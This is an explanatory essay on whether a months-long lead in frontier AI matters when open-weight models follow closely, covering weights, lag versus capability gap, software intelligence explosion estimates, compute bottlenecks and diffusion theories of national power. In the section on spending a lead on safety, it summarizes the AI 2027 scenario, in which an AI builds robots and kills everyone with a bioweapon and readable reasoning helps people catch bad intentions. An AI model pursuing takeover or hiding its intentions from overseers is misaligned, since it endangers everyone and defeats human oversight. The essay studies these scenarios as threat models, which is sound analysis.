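# Does a Lead of a Few Months in AI Matter When Near-Frontier Weights Are Public?

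## What is being compared, and why it is disputed

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large file of numbers, together with the software that runs it. Some companies keep that file private and sell access to the model, while others post it online for anyone to download. The best downloadable models trail the best private ones by some months, and companies and governments spend heavily to be first. Economists, security analysts and the people who build the models disagree about whether being first is worth much when nearly everyone can have something almost as good soon afterwards.

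### Model weights

The numbers in the file are the model's weights, a term that RAND (2024), a US research organization, uses for all the parameters a model acquires in training. RAND's study of how to protect weights cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing leading models at hundreds of millions of dollars. Running a trained model is cheap by comparison, at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words) by RAND's figure. Anyone who obtains a copy of the weights therefore gets the trained model without paying for its training.

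Nobody can undo the publication of a model's weights. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which puts off casual users, but people who saved a copy can still run it and post it elsewhere. The developer cannot force them to install a fix either. When a company finds a flaw in a closed model, it fixes the flaw on its own servers for every customer at once, whereas owners of downloaded weights choose whether to update. Anyone with the weights can also retrain the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Any company, government or criminal with enough hardware therefore has permanent access to at least the capabilities of the best downloadable model released so far.

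People who download a model usually don't get the data and code used to train it. In *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture, Lambert (2026), a researcher who builds such models, kept the term "open source" for releases that include training data and code, which outsiders need to reproduce a model. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the data recipe that the formal definition of open source requires.

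Not everyone who downloads a model can run it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face lists 2.8 trillion parameters. These take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, and 1.4 terabytes when compressed to half a byte each, as is common. Even the smaller size is far more than a home computer can hold in memory. Most users of a model this size will rent it from a company with a data center, much as they would rent a closed one. But many companies can compete to host an open model, and none of them can stop the others from offering it.

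### Three tiers of model

Developers choose from a range of arrangements between secrecy and openness (the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven), but three tiers are enough for comparing leads.

An unreleased model is one that a laboratory has trained and may use for its own work but has not made generally available. No outsider can say who has the best one in December 2026. The obvious candidates are the companies that sell the best released models. In June 2026, Lambert counted only Anthropic and OpenAI among the best closed laboratories in his newsletter Interconnects, and thought it reasonable to expect Google to catch up.

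A released closed model is one that customers can use only through its developer's service. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads this tier on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026).

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. In Raschka's comparison, the best open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the best American one is Amazon's Ergo.

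The advantage a closed model gives over the public depends on whether the model has been released. Only the developer can use an unreleased model. A rival firm can often rent a released one on the day it comes out, but the developer sets the price, can monitor how customers use the model, and can refuse to serve them.

Laboratories may hold a model back for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Lambert expects the leading companies to delay wider access to their best models, partly to save scarce computing power and partly to stop rivals from training on the outputs. Outside comparisons of open and closed models mostly use released models, so they can understate how far ahead the laboratories are. Raschka and Epoch AI both attach this caveat to their own numbers.

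### Lag and capability gap

People describe the distance between two tiers in two ways, and often switch between them. Lag is the time between the first model reaching some level of ability and another model matching it. The capability gap is the difference in ability between two models on the same date. On a chart of ability over time, lag is the horizontal distance between the two curves and the gap is the vertical distance. Epoch AI calculates both from its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines results from many benchmarks. To find the lag on a given day, it takes the best open-weight model available and looks back to the most recent date on which the best model of all was not significantly better. To find the gap, it subtracts the open-weight model's score from that of the best model on the same day.

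A model can match an earlier one without being close to the current best. The online tracker *How far behind is open-source AI?* pairs the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.5 by the time GLM-5.2 came out.

The gap in capability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that it completes half the time. Time horizons have grown by repeated doubling. If the leader's horizon doubles every d months and the follower trails by L months on the same path, the leader's horizon is always 2^(L/d) times the follower's, so the difference between them in hours grows as both horizons lengthen. Mozilla converted the lag between closed and open models this way in September 2026 and got a ratio of 1.74.

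If the ratio stays at 1.74, the follower can do a task of about 7 hours when the leader can do one of 12 hours. When the leader gets to 120 hours, the follower is at about 69. The range of tasks that only the leader can do has widened from 5 hours to about 50, although the lag has not changed. If progress speeds up, the ratio grows. Halving the doubling time with the same lag squares the ratio, from 1.74 to about 3. If progress slows down, the ratio shrinks even if the lag stays constant.

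Still, the wider band is not valuable to everyone. A firm that wants its invoices sorted gains nothing from a model that can also work unattended for two weeks. Lambert expects many businesses to find a model that does the job well enough and keep it, because switching is costly.

Three processes come up constantly in arguments about whether a lead will last:

- **Diffusion** is the spread of a technology from its first users to other firms, sectors and countries. It is usually much slower than the release of new models.
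- **Distillation** is the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which turns the leader's product into teaching material for followers. The essay *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* puts the complaint bluntly: if the claims of distillation are right, open models are "largely hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp."
- **Automated AI research** means AI systems doing the work of designing, training and testing better AI systems. It could favor the leader, whose best research tool may be a model that nobody else has.

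### How the dispute arose

The argument reached the general public in January 2025. On January 20 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. DeepSeek was working under US export controls and appeared to have spent a fraction of what American companies spend. A week later the chipmaker Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day, cutting its market value by roughly $600 billion, and the Nasdaq index fell more than 3%, Fortune (2025) reported. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shook American confidence in 1957.

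R1 made investors doubt that the leading companies could profit from their advantage by charging for closed models, a thesis Fortune (2025) described in a separate article. That plan is in trouble if a competitor can give away a comparable model before the leader has recovered its investment. Others saw a contest between states. The Trump administration had unveiled Stargate, a $500 billion AI program meant to secure American dominance, only the week before. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2025) thought America's AI industry needed shaking up, but also that a Chinese startup's success against Big Tech raised difficult questions for the United States.

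DeepSeek's R1 showed that a follower could close much of a capability gap, but it was weaker evidence than the market reaction suggested. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, an essay that presents a modeling study of AI competition, points out that efficiency gains like DeepSeek's do not necessarily close the gap in deployment and certainly do not close the one in infrastructure. A country can have a model as good as its rival's and still lack the data centers to run it at scale.

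Meanwhile, some people assumed the lead was worth guarding and proposed guarding it more closely. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* that American laboratories should protect their weights and research secrets from China with government-grade security, and predicted that the government would eventually run its own AI project. That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence.

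RAND's researchers were more careful on this point. They left open which models deserve protection, but one consideration they listed was whether comparable capabilities are already available by other means. They saw no value in securing particular copies of a model once its developer had made it public. If public weights equivalent to a secret model will be free to download some months from now, the only benefit of guarding the secret model is what its holder can do in the meantime.

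People also dispute whether public weights should be allowed at all. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in summer 2026 and decided against it. *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (Lambert, 2026) collects several essays from that debate, including Lambert's own case against a ban. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the wide spread of open-weight models as inevitable and calls for work on resilience to their risks.

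### What a lead could be good for

People who ask whether a lead "matters" can mean quite different things, and evidence that answers one version of the question may be of little help with the others.

**Company profit.** A lead is worth money if customers will pay much more for the best model than for one slightly behind it. Lambert calls this the largest debate about the future balance between open and closed AI. He thinks people who rely on coding agents will keep paying for the best model (he would pay $2,000 a month himself), while a larger and more competitive market develops around cheaper open models. No single lead has to last, because a company that is always some months ahead can keep charging for its newest model, provided it can afford to keep renewing the lead.

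**State power.** For a state that wants military or economic power from AI, a lead of a few months matters only if the state can use it to do something a rival cannot undo after catching up. The extreme case is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. RAND calls the economic counterpart a decisive economic advantage, meaning a lead that compounds until the follower can no longer restore the balance. A country could have the world's most profitable AI companies without having either advantage. The dispute also concerns power within countries, and here the Singapore document counts decentralization among the benefits of open weights.

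**Time to slow down for safety.** A laboratory that is some months ahead could stop to test a model it does not trust and still be first when it starts again. Aschenbrenner made this argument for an American lead over China. Here lag matters more than the capability gap, because a pause uses up the leader's time advantage. Public weights limit what a pause can achieve, since it cannot keep a dangerous ability out of circulation once somebody else has published a model that has it. A company or state that uses its lead for safety also cannot use that time to gain profit or power, which is one reason to doubt that it will pause.

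There are two main views on whether a short lead matters. One is that a lead of a few months can compound into a lasting advantage, especially if AI systems take over AI research and the leader's models speed up the development of their successors. The other is that leads at the frontier keep shrinking, and that the lasting advantage goes to whoever puts good-enough models to the widest use.

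## The view that a few months can compound into a lasting advantage

The view that a short lead can become a lasting advantage rests mostly on automated AI research. The argument is older than today's models. One of its main proponents later found a mistake in his own version, and that mistake matters a good deal for public weights.

### How long a lead has to be

Nick Bostrom described the idea of a decisive strategic advantage in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Whether the leading project gets one depends on how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and on how far behind the next project is. Bostrom was unsure about the speed but thought the transition could plausibly take days or weeks. At that speed, a rival one month behind would still be working with human-level AI when the leader completed the transition, so almost any lead would be enough.

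Others expected something slower, like the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed, with many companies and countries advancing together. They reasoned that no single project could dominate the world, because none could invent more than everyone else combined. In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, argued that even a gradual transition could produce a decisive strategic advantage.

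Kokotajlo started from military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and in his judgment the strongest country of the industrial era could on several occasions have beaten the entire world of thirty years earlier. No country took over because none ever got thirty years ahead of its rivals. But if technology moved 10 to 100 times faster, thirty years of progress would take between four months and three years, and leads of that length are common. Because all projects can use public discoveries, the one with the most secrets of its own is ahead, even if the others together discover more. He estimated a chance of 30% or more that, in a gradual transition, some project would become able to dominate.

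A few months later he realized that he had mixed up two measures of a lead: the number of secret ideas a project holds, and the time a rival would need to catch up. He compared two projects that keep all their ideas secret to identical cars joining a highway three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows as they speed up, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If the leader instead gets 90% of its ideas from public sources, it is as though a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance between them grows slightly, but the lead in time shrinks much more, because both cars now cover the same distance faster.

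Kokotajlo still thought that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough for anyone who could keep it, and that a company doing about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of the transition would probably succeed. But he no longer thought that a project could easily hold such a lead while the world sped up around it.

Public weights give every laboratory with enough chips a capable research assistant, so they speed up followers as well as the leader. The argument for compounding therefore depends on how much of a leader's progress comes from things it keeps to itself. Automated AI research could raise that share a lot if it runs on an unreleased model.

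### The case from people close to the laboratories

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that superintelligence would bring "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". He feared that authoritarian states would use it for conquest abroad and total control at home. He thought China had a clear path to competing, at least until American laboratories drastically improved their security.

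In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expected that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He argued that both the United States and China would have such AI if China could get the chips, and that otherwise only the United States and its allies would, at least for a while. He called it unclear whether that would last, but said that because AI can help make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

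This view depends more on a lead in chips than on a few months' lead in software. Amodei judged that DeepSeek's V3 came close to the performance of American models 7 to 10 months older, at a lower cost that was roughly in line with the existing trend. He expected both American and Chinese laboratories to apply DeepSeek's efficiency techniques to much larger training runs, so the side with more chips would still lead. He has a commercial interest in chip export controls that handicap a competitor, though he wrote that the controls were not a way to avoid competition.

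*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes how such a lead could compound. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, is 3 to 9 months ahead of its competitors. It focuses on AI that speeds up AI research, because the more of its research it can automate, the faster it can pull away from its American rivals and from DeepCent, a Chinese company.

### How AI research could feed on itself

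Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, asked whether software progress would keep accelerating or slow down if AI systems did all the work of AI research while the stock of chips stayed fixed. By software they mean everything other than hardware: algorithms, training methods, data, and the tools built around a model. They expected the research workforce to jump in size, because the chips needed to train a frontier model can afterwards run many copies of it, probably hundreds of thousands at the time they wrote and millions within a few years.

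The standard equation for this comes from the economist Charles Jones. In the form that Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives it, with R for research effort:

growth rate of A = θ · R^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is the level of software, measured by how much research work a given set of chips can do, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much additional effort helps at any one time, and is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's efforts. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become as software gets better.

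While people do the research, R depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, R rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, every improvement in software raises the rate of improvement. The ratio r = λ/β therefore settles the matter:

- If r is above 1, progress keeps speeding up. Eth and Davidson call this a software intelligence explosion.
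- If r is exactly 1, software doubles at a constant pace.
- If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last and progress fizzles.

r is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort ever spent on it doubles. If r is 3, each doubling of software takes 1.26 times as much work as the one before, but the AI workforce is twice as productive, so the doubling takes only 0.63 times as long. If the first doubling took a month, infinitely many doublings would take less than three months. Physical limits rule that out, and r must fall toward zero as software approaches them.

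### Whether r exceeds 1

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the effort behind it has grown. Eth and Davidson collected most of the figures below, largely from earlier work by Epoch AI. The figure for the whole economy is from Epoch AI's article.

| Area | Estimate of r | What it rests on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer vision | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) | Computing needed to train image recognizers, against numbers of researchers |
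| Chess programs | 0.83 | Gains from updates to the Stockfish engine, against the number of tests run |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Amount of data needed for training, against numbers of researchers |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | One average growth rate, against numbers of researchers |
| Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers | 3.5 | One average growth rate, against numbers of researchers |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | 28% efficiency gain a year, against about 7% growth in programmers and graduates |
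| Whole US economy | 0.25 to 0.32 | Productivity, against research effort |

Epoch AI puts the most weight on chess, where there is a detailed record of both effort and results. The chess estimate is below 1, but not by enough to rule out a value above 1. Epoch AI's other software estimates are mostly above 1, but none is statistically distinguishable from 1. The equation uses the cost of running a model as a researcher, and several of these estimates measure something slightly different. The vision estimate, for example, measures the cost of training. Epoch AI concluded that the data did not provide strong evidence for a software intelligence explosion.

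Eth and Davidson used much the same numbers but were more optimistic about acceleration because they adjusted for factors missing from the data. They allowed up to a doubling for improvements made after a model's main training, such as fine-tuning and better tools, and plausibly another doubling for new abilities that efficiency measures miss. That gave them a best guess of 1 to 4, which they cut to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had a growing supply of chips and the scenario assumes a fixed one. They put the probability of a software intelligence explosion under these conditions at 30% to 60%.

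Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, make such adjustments one at a time. They started with an estimate of 1.4 from computer vision and raised it to 2.8 for new abilities, then to 4 for later-stage improvements. They then lowered it to 3 because the supply of chips for experiments is fixed, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer pick easy wins at each new scale of hardware, and to 1.2 because returns should worsen by 2030. Removing either upward step would have put the result below 1. Their range of 0.4 to 3.6 is a fairer summary of what anyone knows than the median of 1.2.

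Their forecast depends on the initial speed-up from automation as well as on r. They assumed that full automation would immediately make software progress between 2 and 32 times faster than in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. On that assumption, they gave about 60% odds that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one year, and about 20% odds for more than ten years. They put the chance of events moving faster than in *AI 2027* at only about 20%. That scenario's median forecast has AI go from a superhuman programmer to a superintelligent AI researcher in eight months, which they translated into roughly six years of progress at recent rates. If that happened, a rival three months behind would be more than two years behind at those rates.

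### What three months are worth

Eth and Davidson estimated that AI software had been doubling in efficiency about every six months. At that pace, a three-month lead is half a doubling, so the leader's software is about 1.4 times as efficient as the follower's. If research went ten times as fast, software would double about every 18 days, and a three-month lead would be five doublings, making the leader's software about 32 times as efficient.

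Kokotajlo's mistake is to assume that the lead stays at three months. It does if each laboratory speeds up only when its own model becomes good enough to do the research. But if both can download or rent the model that does the research, and so speed up on the same day, the lead in time shrinks. The leader is still half a doubling ahead, a factor of 1.4, but at the new pace the follower can cover that distance in about nine days.

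A lead is therefore worth the larger factor when only the leader has the model that speeds up research, and the smaller factor when everybody has it. The actual value is likely to fall in between, because followers who use public weights would speed up their research later than the leader and with a somewhat weaker model.

What happens after that depends on r. The table below shows the equation's results for two laboratories three months apart, each of which takes one month to complete its first doubling after automating its research. The results assume that λ is 1, r stays constant, and the follower gets no help from public models.

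| r | Leader's advantage after 3 months | After 8 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 5 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 8 times |
| 1.2 | 11 times | about 2,000 times |

If r is below 1, the lead produces a large advantage that then shrinks even if the follower does nothing unusual, while above 1 the advantage grows faster and faster. The last figure is too high to take literally, because r falls as software improves. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, progress accelerates until efficiency has improved by a few factors of ten, and then slows. The leader in that case would be very far ahead for a time, and would need to secure a lasting advantage before the gap narrowed.

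### Spending the lead on safety

Aschenbrenner also valued a lead as a margin for error. "Every month of lead will matter for safety too," he wrote. He most feared a tight race in which democracies and authoritarian states both went through an intelligence explosion at full speed, each too afraid of the other to be careful.

*AI 2027* has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which it slows down. In the race ending, the AI builds up an army of robots and then kills everyone with a bioweapon. In the slowdown ending, the US government combines the leading American projects, which gives OpenBrain enough computing power to be careful and still stay ahead. Outside researchers are brought in to help with safety, and the company switches to a type of model whose written reasoning stays readable, so that people can catch bad intentions as they emerge. But the superintelligence answers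 to a handful of company leaders and officials, who gain power over everyone else. These stories illustrate what the writers think a lead is for, but they aren't evidence of how likely either outcome is.

Compounding adds more to a lead's value for gaining power than to its value for safety. A follower three months behind reaches the leader's current level in three months, whether the leader is 1.4 times or 32 times as capable. The people who inspect a model, argue about the results and decide what to do still work at human speed. The leader gets more out of those months only if its AI can do much of the safety work and people have good reason to trust it.

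Using the lead for safety also reduces the lead. Davidson and Houlden's forecast assumes that nobody pauses to understand what is happening, check that development is safe, or assess legal risk, so a company that did those things would progress more slowly than forecast. Halting chip purchases wouldn't be enough of a pause. Eth and Davidson estimated that even if progress gradually faded, software alone could improve AI for a year or so at about the recent overall rate. They suggested that companies commit in advance not to exceed some multiple of the recent pace, such as five times, without specific protections. Each company would need assurance that its rivals were keeping to the limit, but outsiders can't easily see software progress inside a company.

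Public weights shorten the time a leading laboratory has to compound its advantage. If a laboratory is nine months ahead of its nearest competitor but only three months ahead of the best public model, it has three months, because the competitor can drop its own model and build on the public one. This applies to competitors with large data centers, since downloading the weights doesn't provide the chips needed to run large numbers of automated researchers.

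If public models make first place less valuable, they may compensate slightly by giving companies less reason to skip tests to get there. This depends on companies believing that the lead won't compound, and the people most worried about a race believe it will.

### Experiments need chips

The growth equation treats research as pure thinking. AI researchers also run experiments, and a million automated researchers sharing a fixed number of chips might have too few to run them. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have historically improved similarly fast. One explanation is that better hardware let researchers try more complex ideas, in which case software progress could stall if hardware stopped improving.

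How much this matters depends on how well thinking can substitute for chips, which economists describe with a parameter, ρ. When ρ is below zero, a shortage of either input limits what more of the other can achieve. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through the case of ρ = −0.2, in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about thirtyfold.

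The ceiling is very sensitive to ρ. If labor and chips have equal weight, it is 2^(−1/ρ), which gives 32 for ρ = −0.2, 4 for −0.5 and 2 for −1. A ceiling of 32 easily allows the tenfold speed-up in the example above. With a ceiling of 2, software would double every three months at best, and a three-month lead would never exceed a factor of two.

Davidson and Houlden took a middle position in which ρ is zero, so there is no hard ceiling, but extra labor alone speeds up progress much less than extra labor and chips together. In their model, replacing each human researcher with 30 copies of an AI that thinks 30 times as fast multiplies labor by 900 and makes progress about 15 times faster. The other evidence they cite is mostly opinion. When researchers asked five AI specialists how much such a workforce would speed up AI progress as a whole, the answers ranged from 2 to 20 times.

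Eth and Davidson offered several ways around a shortage of chips. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. Small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for example, forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Automated researchers could also design experiments better and stop bad ones early. Eth and Davidson admitted that the most informative experiments might have to be nearly as large as the best current models, in which case making small ones more efficient wouldn't help much. They considered the question open.

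Training time is a related obstacle, since the largest models can take months to train. Eth and Davidson proposed using part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If the first run took two months and each later run took three-quarters as long as the last, any number of runs would fit into eight months. If each took nine-tenths as long, the limit would be 20 months. Training time is a serious constraint on a short lead, because with two-month runs a follower three months behind is only one or two models behind.

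*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that existing claims rest on weak data and misspecified models, and that targeted experiments are the best way forward. That seems right, especially for ρ. If chips turn out to be the binding constraint, the argument survives in Amodei's version. The advantage would go to whoever had the most chips, and a few months' lead in software would matter less.

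### Ideas get harder to find

The β term in the equation already accounts for this objection. The low estimates of r for the US economy as a whole mean that research has generally needed ever more effort to keep progress going. If AI research came to resemble other fields, having AI do the research wouldn't be enough to cause an explosion.

Proponents reply that software has been an unusually productive field and may still have a long way to go. Davidson and Houlden guessed that, when AI first automates its own research, efficiency could still improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten. Part of that guess rests on a comparison with the human brain. They estimate that a human learns what they know over a lifetime with about 10^24 calculations, whereas training the first fully automated AI researcher might take 10^28. If a brain can learn with ten thousand times less computation, software should be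 able to close at least some of that gap. The remaining factors come from guesses about better data and learning methods, which Davidson and Houlden call a massive remaining uncertainty.

Even if ideas quickly get harder to find, a lead can be valuable for a while. With r at 0.7 and a first doubling in one month, Eth and Davidson calculated that a year of software progress alone would about equal a recent year of software and hardware progress combined. The follower would get the same gains a few months later, and the delay would matter less each month.

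### Turning ability into power

A better research model isn't worth much to its owner until it yields money, weapons or influence. Critics of Kokotajlo's post pointed out that an AI project needs chips, electricity and capital from the rest of the economy, and has to sell something to pay for them. They argued that a project that kept everything secret would lose ground to competitors that traded. Kokotajlo replied that a government could tax a booming economy and give the money to a secret project. A company can also sell the use of a model without revealing how it works, as the closed laboratories do, although selling access exposes them to distillation.

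Amodei's own essay gives a reason to doubt that AI ability decides the balance of power between states. He thought that if the United States and China had equally good AI, China could direct more talent, money and attention to military uses. Combined with its industrial base, this might give China a commanding lead in everything. By the same reasoning, a small American lead in AI might only offset a Chinese lead in factories.

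Aschenbrenner compares AI to the nuclear bomb, but the American lead in nuclear weapons was much longer than anyone's lead in AI. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four years to build its own bomb. During those years the United States had a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world, but did not turn it into permanent dominance. Bostrom's concept is about what a leader could do, so one can answer that the Americans had the ability and chose not to use it. But a leader in AI would face rivals who already had a slightly older version of the same technology, since they could download it.

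Governments may also not behave as the strategists expect. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog post by Dubach, checks the 2024 forecasts and finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Commercial deals and looser export controls went against the security response Aschenbrenner had predicted. A government that wanted to use a lead of a few months would have to notice it, agree on a purpose and act before the next public model came out.

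## The view that adoption counts for more than the lead

A better model does little for a company or a country until people put it to work, which takes much longer than downloading it. Somebody has to build products around the model, and customers have to learn the products and reorganize their work. People who hold this view think adoption is slow, and that countries and firms differ greatly in how well they manage it. If they are right, a few months' lead in models has little effect on who comes out ahead.

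Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, came to this view by studying the history of great powers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists, came to it by studying how AI capabilities move from invention to everyday use.

### General-purpose technologies and national power

Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) tries to explain why industrial revolutions have let one country overtake another. Ding argues that power shifts toward the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely through its economy. Such a technology, of which electricity is the standard example, keeps improving, has uses in most industries, and becomes more valuable as people invent things to go with it. Many scholars instead credit leading sectors. In their account, a country dominates the newest fast-growing industries, earns something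 like monopoly profits from them, and turns the money into power. Ding thinks this account overstates the role of invention.

Electricity also shows why the spread takes so long. In older factories, one steam engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Ding told Jordan Schneider in the interview *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* that electric power raised productivity only after owners gave each machine its own drive and rearranged the floor. Electric power also needed central power stations, which needed steam turbines. In the South China Morning Post interview *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding said that electrification raised American productivity only four decades after the first dynamo.

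On this theory, the scarce input is people who can apply a technology that somebody else invented. Ding calls the institutions that train them skill infrastructure, such as the mechanics' institutes that held night lectures in the first industrial revolution and the computer science degree programs of the third. A country that trains enough of these people sustains faster productivity growth for decades, and its government can turn the resulting wealth into military strength and influence. In *The Innovation Fallacy* (2024), an essay for Foreign Affairs, Ding wrote that without diffusion "even the most extraordinary advances will not matter."

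### Britain, Germany and Japan

Ding attributes Britain's rise in the first industrial revolution more to the gradual spread of iron machinery through the whole economy than to the cotton textiles and inventors such as James Watt that accounts of it tend to feature. Iron machinery spread further in Britain than in France or the Netherlands, and economic historians have traced this to a higher average level of technical literacy. Britain had many machinists and early mechanical engineers who could put new machines to use in many trades.

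The second industrial revolution, from about 1870 to 1914, is the case most relevant to AI. Germany led in chemicals and had research centers that Ding compares to the AI laboratory DeepMind, yet the United States became the leading economic power and overtook Britain in efficiency. Ding attributes this to interchangeable parts and machine tools, which American manufacturers used to make sewing machines, bicycles and many other products. Land-grant universities trained mechanical engineers across the country. Even in chemistry, the United States made up for inventing less by training more chemical engineers, who applied European discoveries in many industries.

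In the 1980s many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States. Japanese companies had won large market shares in consumer electronics and important semiconductor components, and Japan reached about 90% of American productivity before stalling in the 1990s. Ding argues that Japan was slower to adopt computers throughout its economy because it trained too few software engineers. It had concentrated on a few centers of excellence, while American universities were freer to create new courses and took in many foreign students. He also tested the link between software education and computerization statistically across a wider group of countries.

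Japan is a useful test because the leading-sector theory predicted the wrong outcome, but other things held Japan back too. In the roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), David Kang pointed to Japan's smaller population and to decades in which its governments avoided economic reform. Ding replied that Japan's challenge had been real, since its total output reached 71% of America's, and he had already told Schneider that fiscal and monetary policy played a part in the stall. The Japanese case is good evidence that dominating new industries isn't enough, but weaker evidence that computers explain the stall.

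Daniel Drezner objected that the theory works only in hindsight, because nobody can reliably identify a general-purpose technology in advance. Ding answered that researchers can try to, for example by counting how many classes of patents mention a technology. The objection is now much weaker for AI, because people already use the same models to write software and to sort pathology slides.

### AI as an ordinary technology

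In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will affect society through the same slow steps as electricity and the internet did. They count both as "normal" technologies, so the term includes technologies with major effects.

They distinguish four steps, which people tend to run together when they talk about AI progress. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* illustrate each with the example of writing software:

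| Step | What happens | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods and capabilities | Large language models |
| Innovation | Companies build products on them | An AI code editor |
| Early adoption | People and firms start using the products | Individuals make simple apps with AI |
| Adaptation | Work, organizations and laws change to suit | Extreme personalization of software |

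Each step has its own speed limit. Invention can be very fast without the others speeding up much, because a model that scores well on a test still has to be made into a useful product, and companies still have to reorganize to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor think adoption is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. Adaptation can be slower still, because it often requires many people to act together. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of American air traffic control, which still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century even though the cost of not modernizing is enormous and well known.

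In a companion guide published in September 2025 on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they stressed that they were not predicting a slowdown in AI research. They expect slow effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", so neither a poor new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their view. This position is consistent, but it means that the progress of models, the evidence people follow most closely, can't settle the question. They proposed watching for AI agents that could transform real work, and accepted that such agents would be a much harder test of their claims about other barriers.

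One example from proponents of this view shows that barriers to adoption can fall quickly. Nearly a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, hardly anyone was using them. Use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing automatically when to think, so that users no longer had to pick a thinking model from a menu. Reorganizing a hospital is harder, but the companies with the best models are starting to help with that kind of work too. OpenAI, for example, has sent engineers to the tractor maker John Deere and to farmers to set up personalized advice on pesticides. If the leading laboratories become good at deployment, the one with the best model could also achieve the widest use.

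In *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) limit their case for slow effects to economic growth and jobs. They acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to reorganize a company or wait for a regulator before using a new ability to do harm. For misuse they rely on a different argument, about whether attackers or defenders benefit more from a given capability and how well society can prepare. A short lead could therefore still matter in hacking.

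### What public weights add

Public weights come close to giving every adopter the same starting model. Ding told the South China Morning Post that what counts is which country can get breakthroughs from its leading laboratories to small firms in Qinghai, an inland Chinese province, or in Iowa, where he grew up. A firm in either place can now download the same model or pay the cheapest host to run it. Firms still differ in whether they have anyone who can adapt the model to their work, and whether their managers and regulators allow it.

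Faster adoption can outweigh a lead of a few months in models. Suppose one insurer uses the best closed model and takes three years to rebuild its claims handling. Another waits three months for an equally good open-weight model and takes two years. The second insurer finishes nine months earlier. Its advantage is also likely to last longer than any lead in models, because an insurer that has reorganized can switch to a newer model at any time.

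Publication also prevents the leader from keeping a technology to itself, but Ding didn't think a country could do that with a general-purpose technology anyway. He told Schneider that such technologies were not like pharmaceutical secrets. A country gains much more from using them at scale than from collecting monopoly profits. Open weights also suit users who can't send their data to someone else's servers. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* credits Chinese models with a diffusion advantage because users keep control of their data and pay less for deployment.

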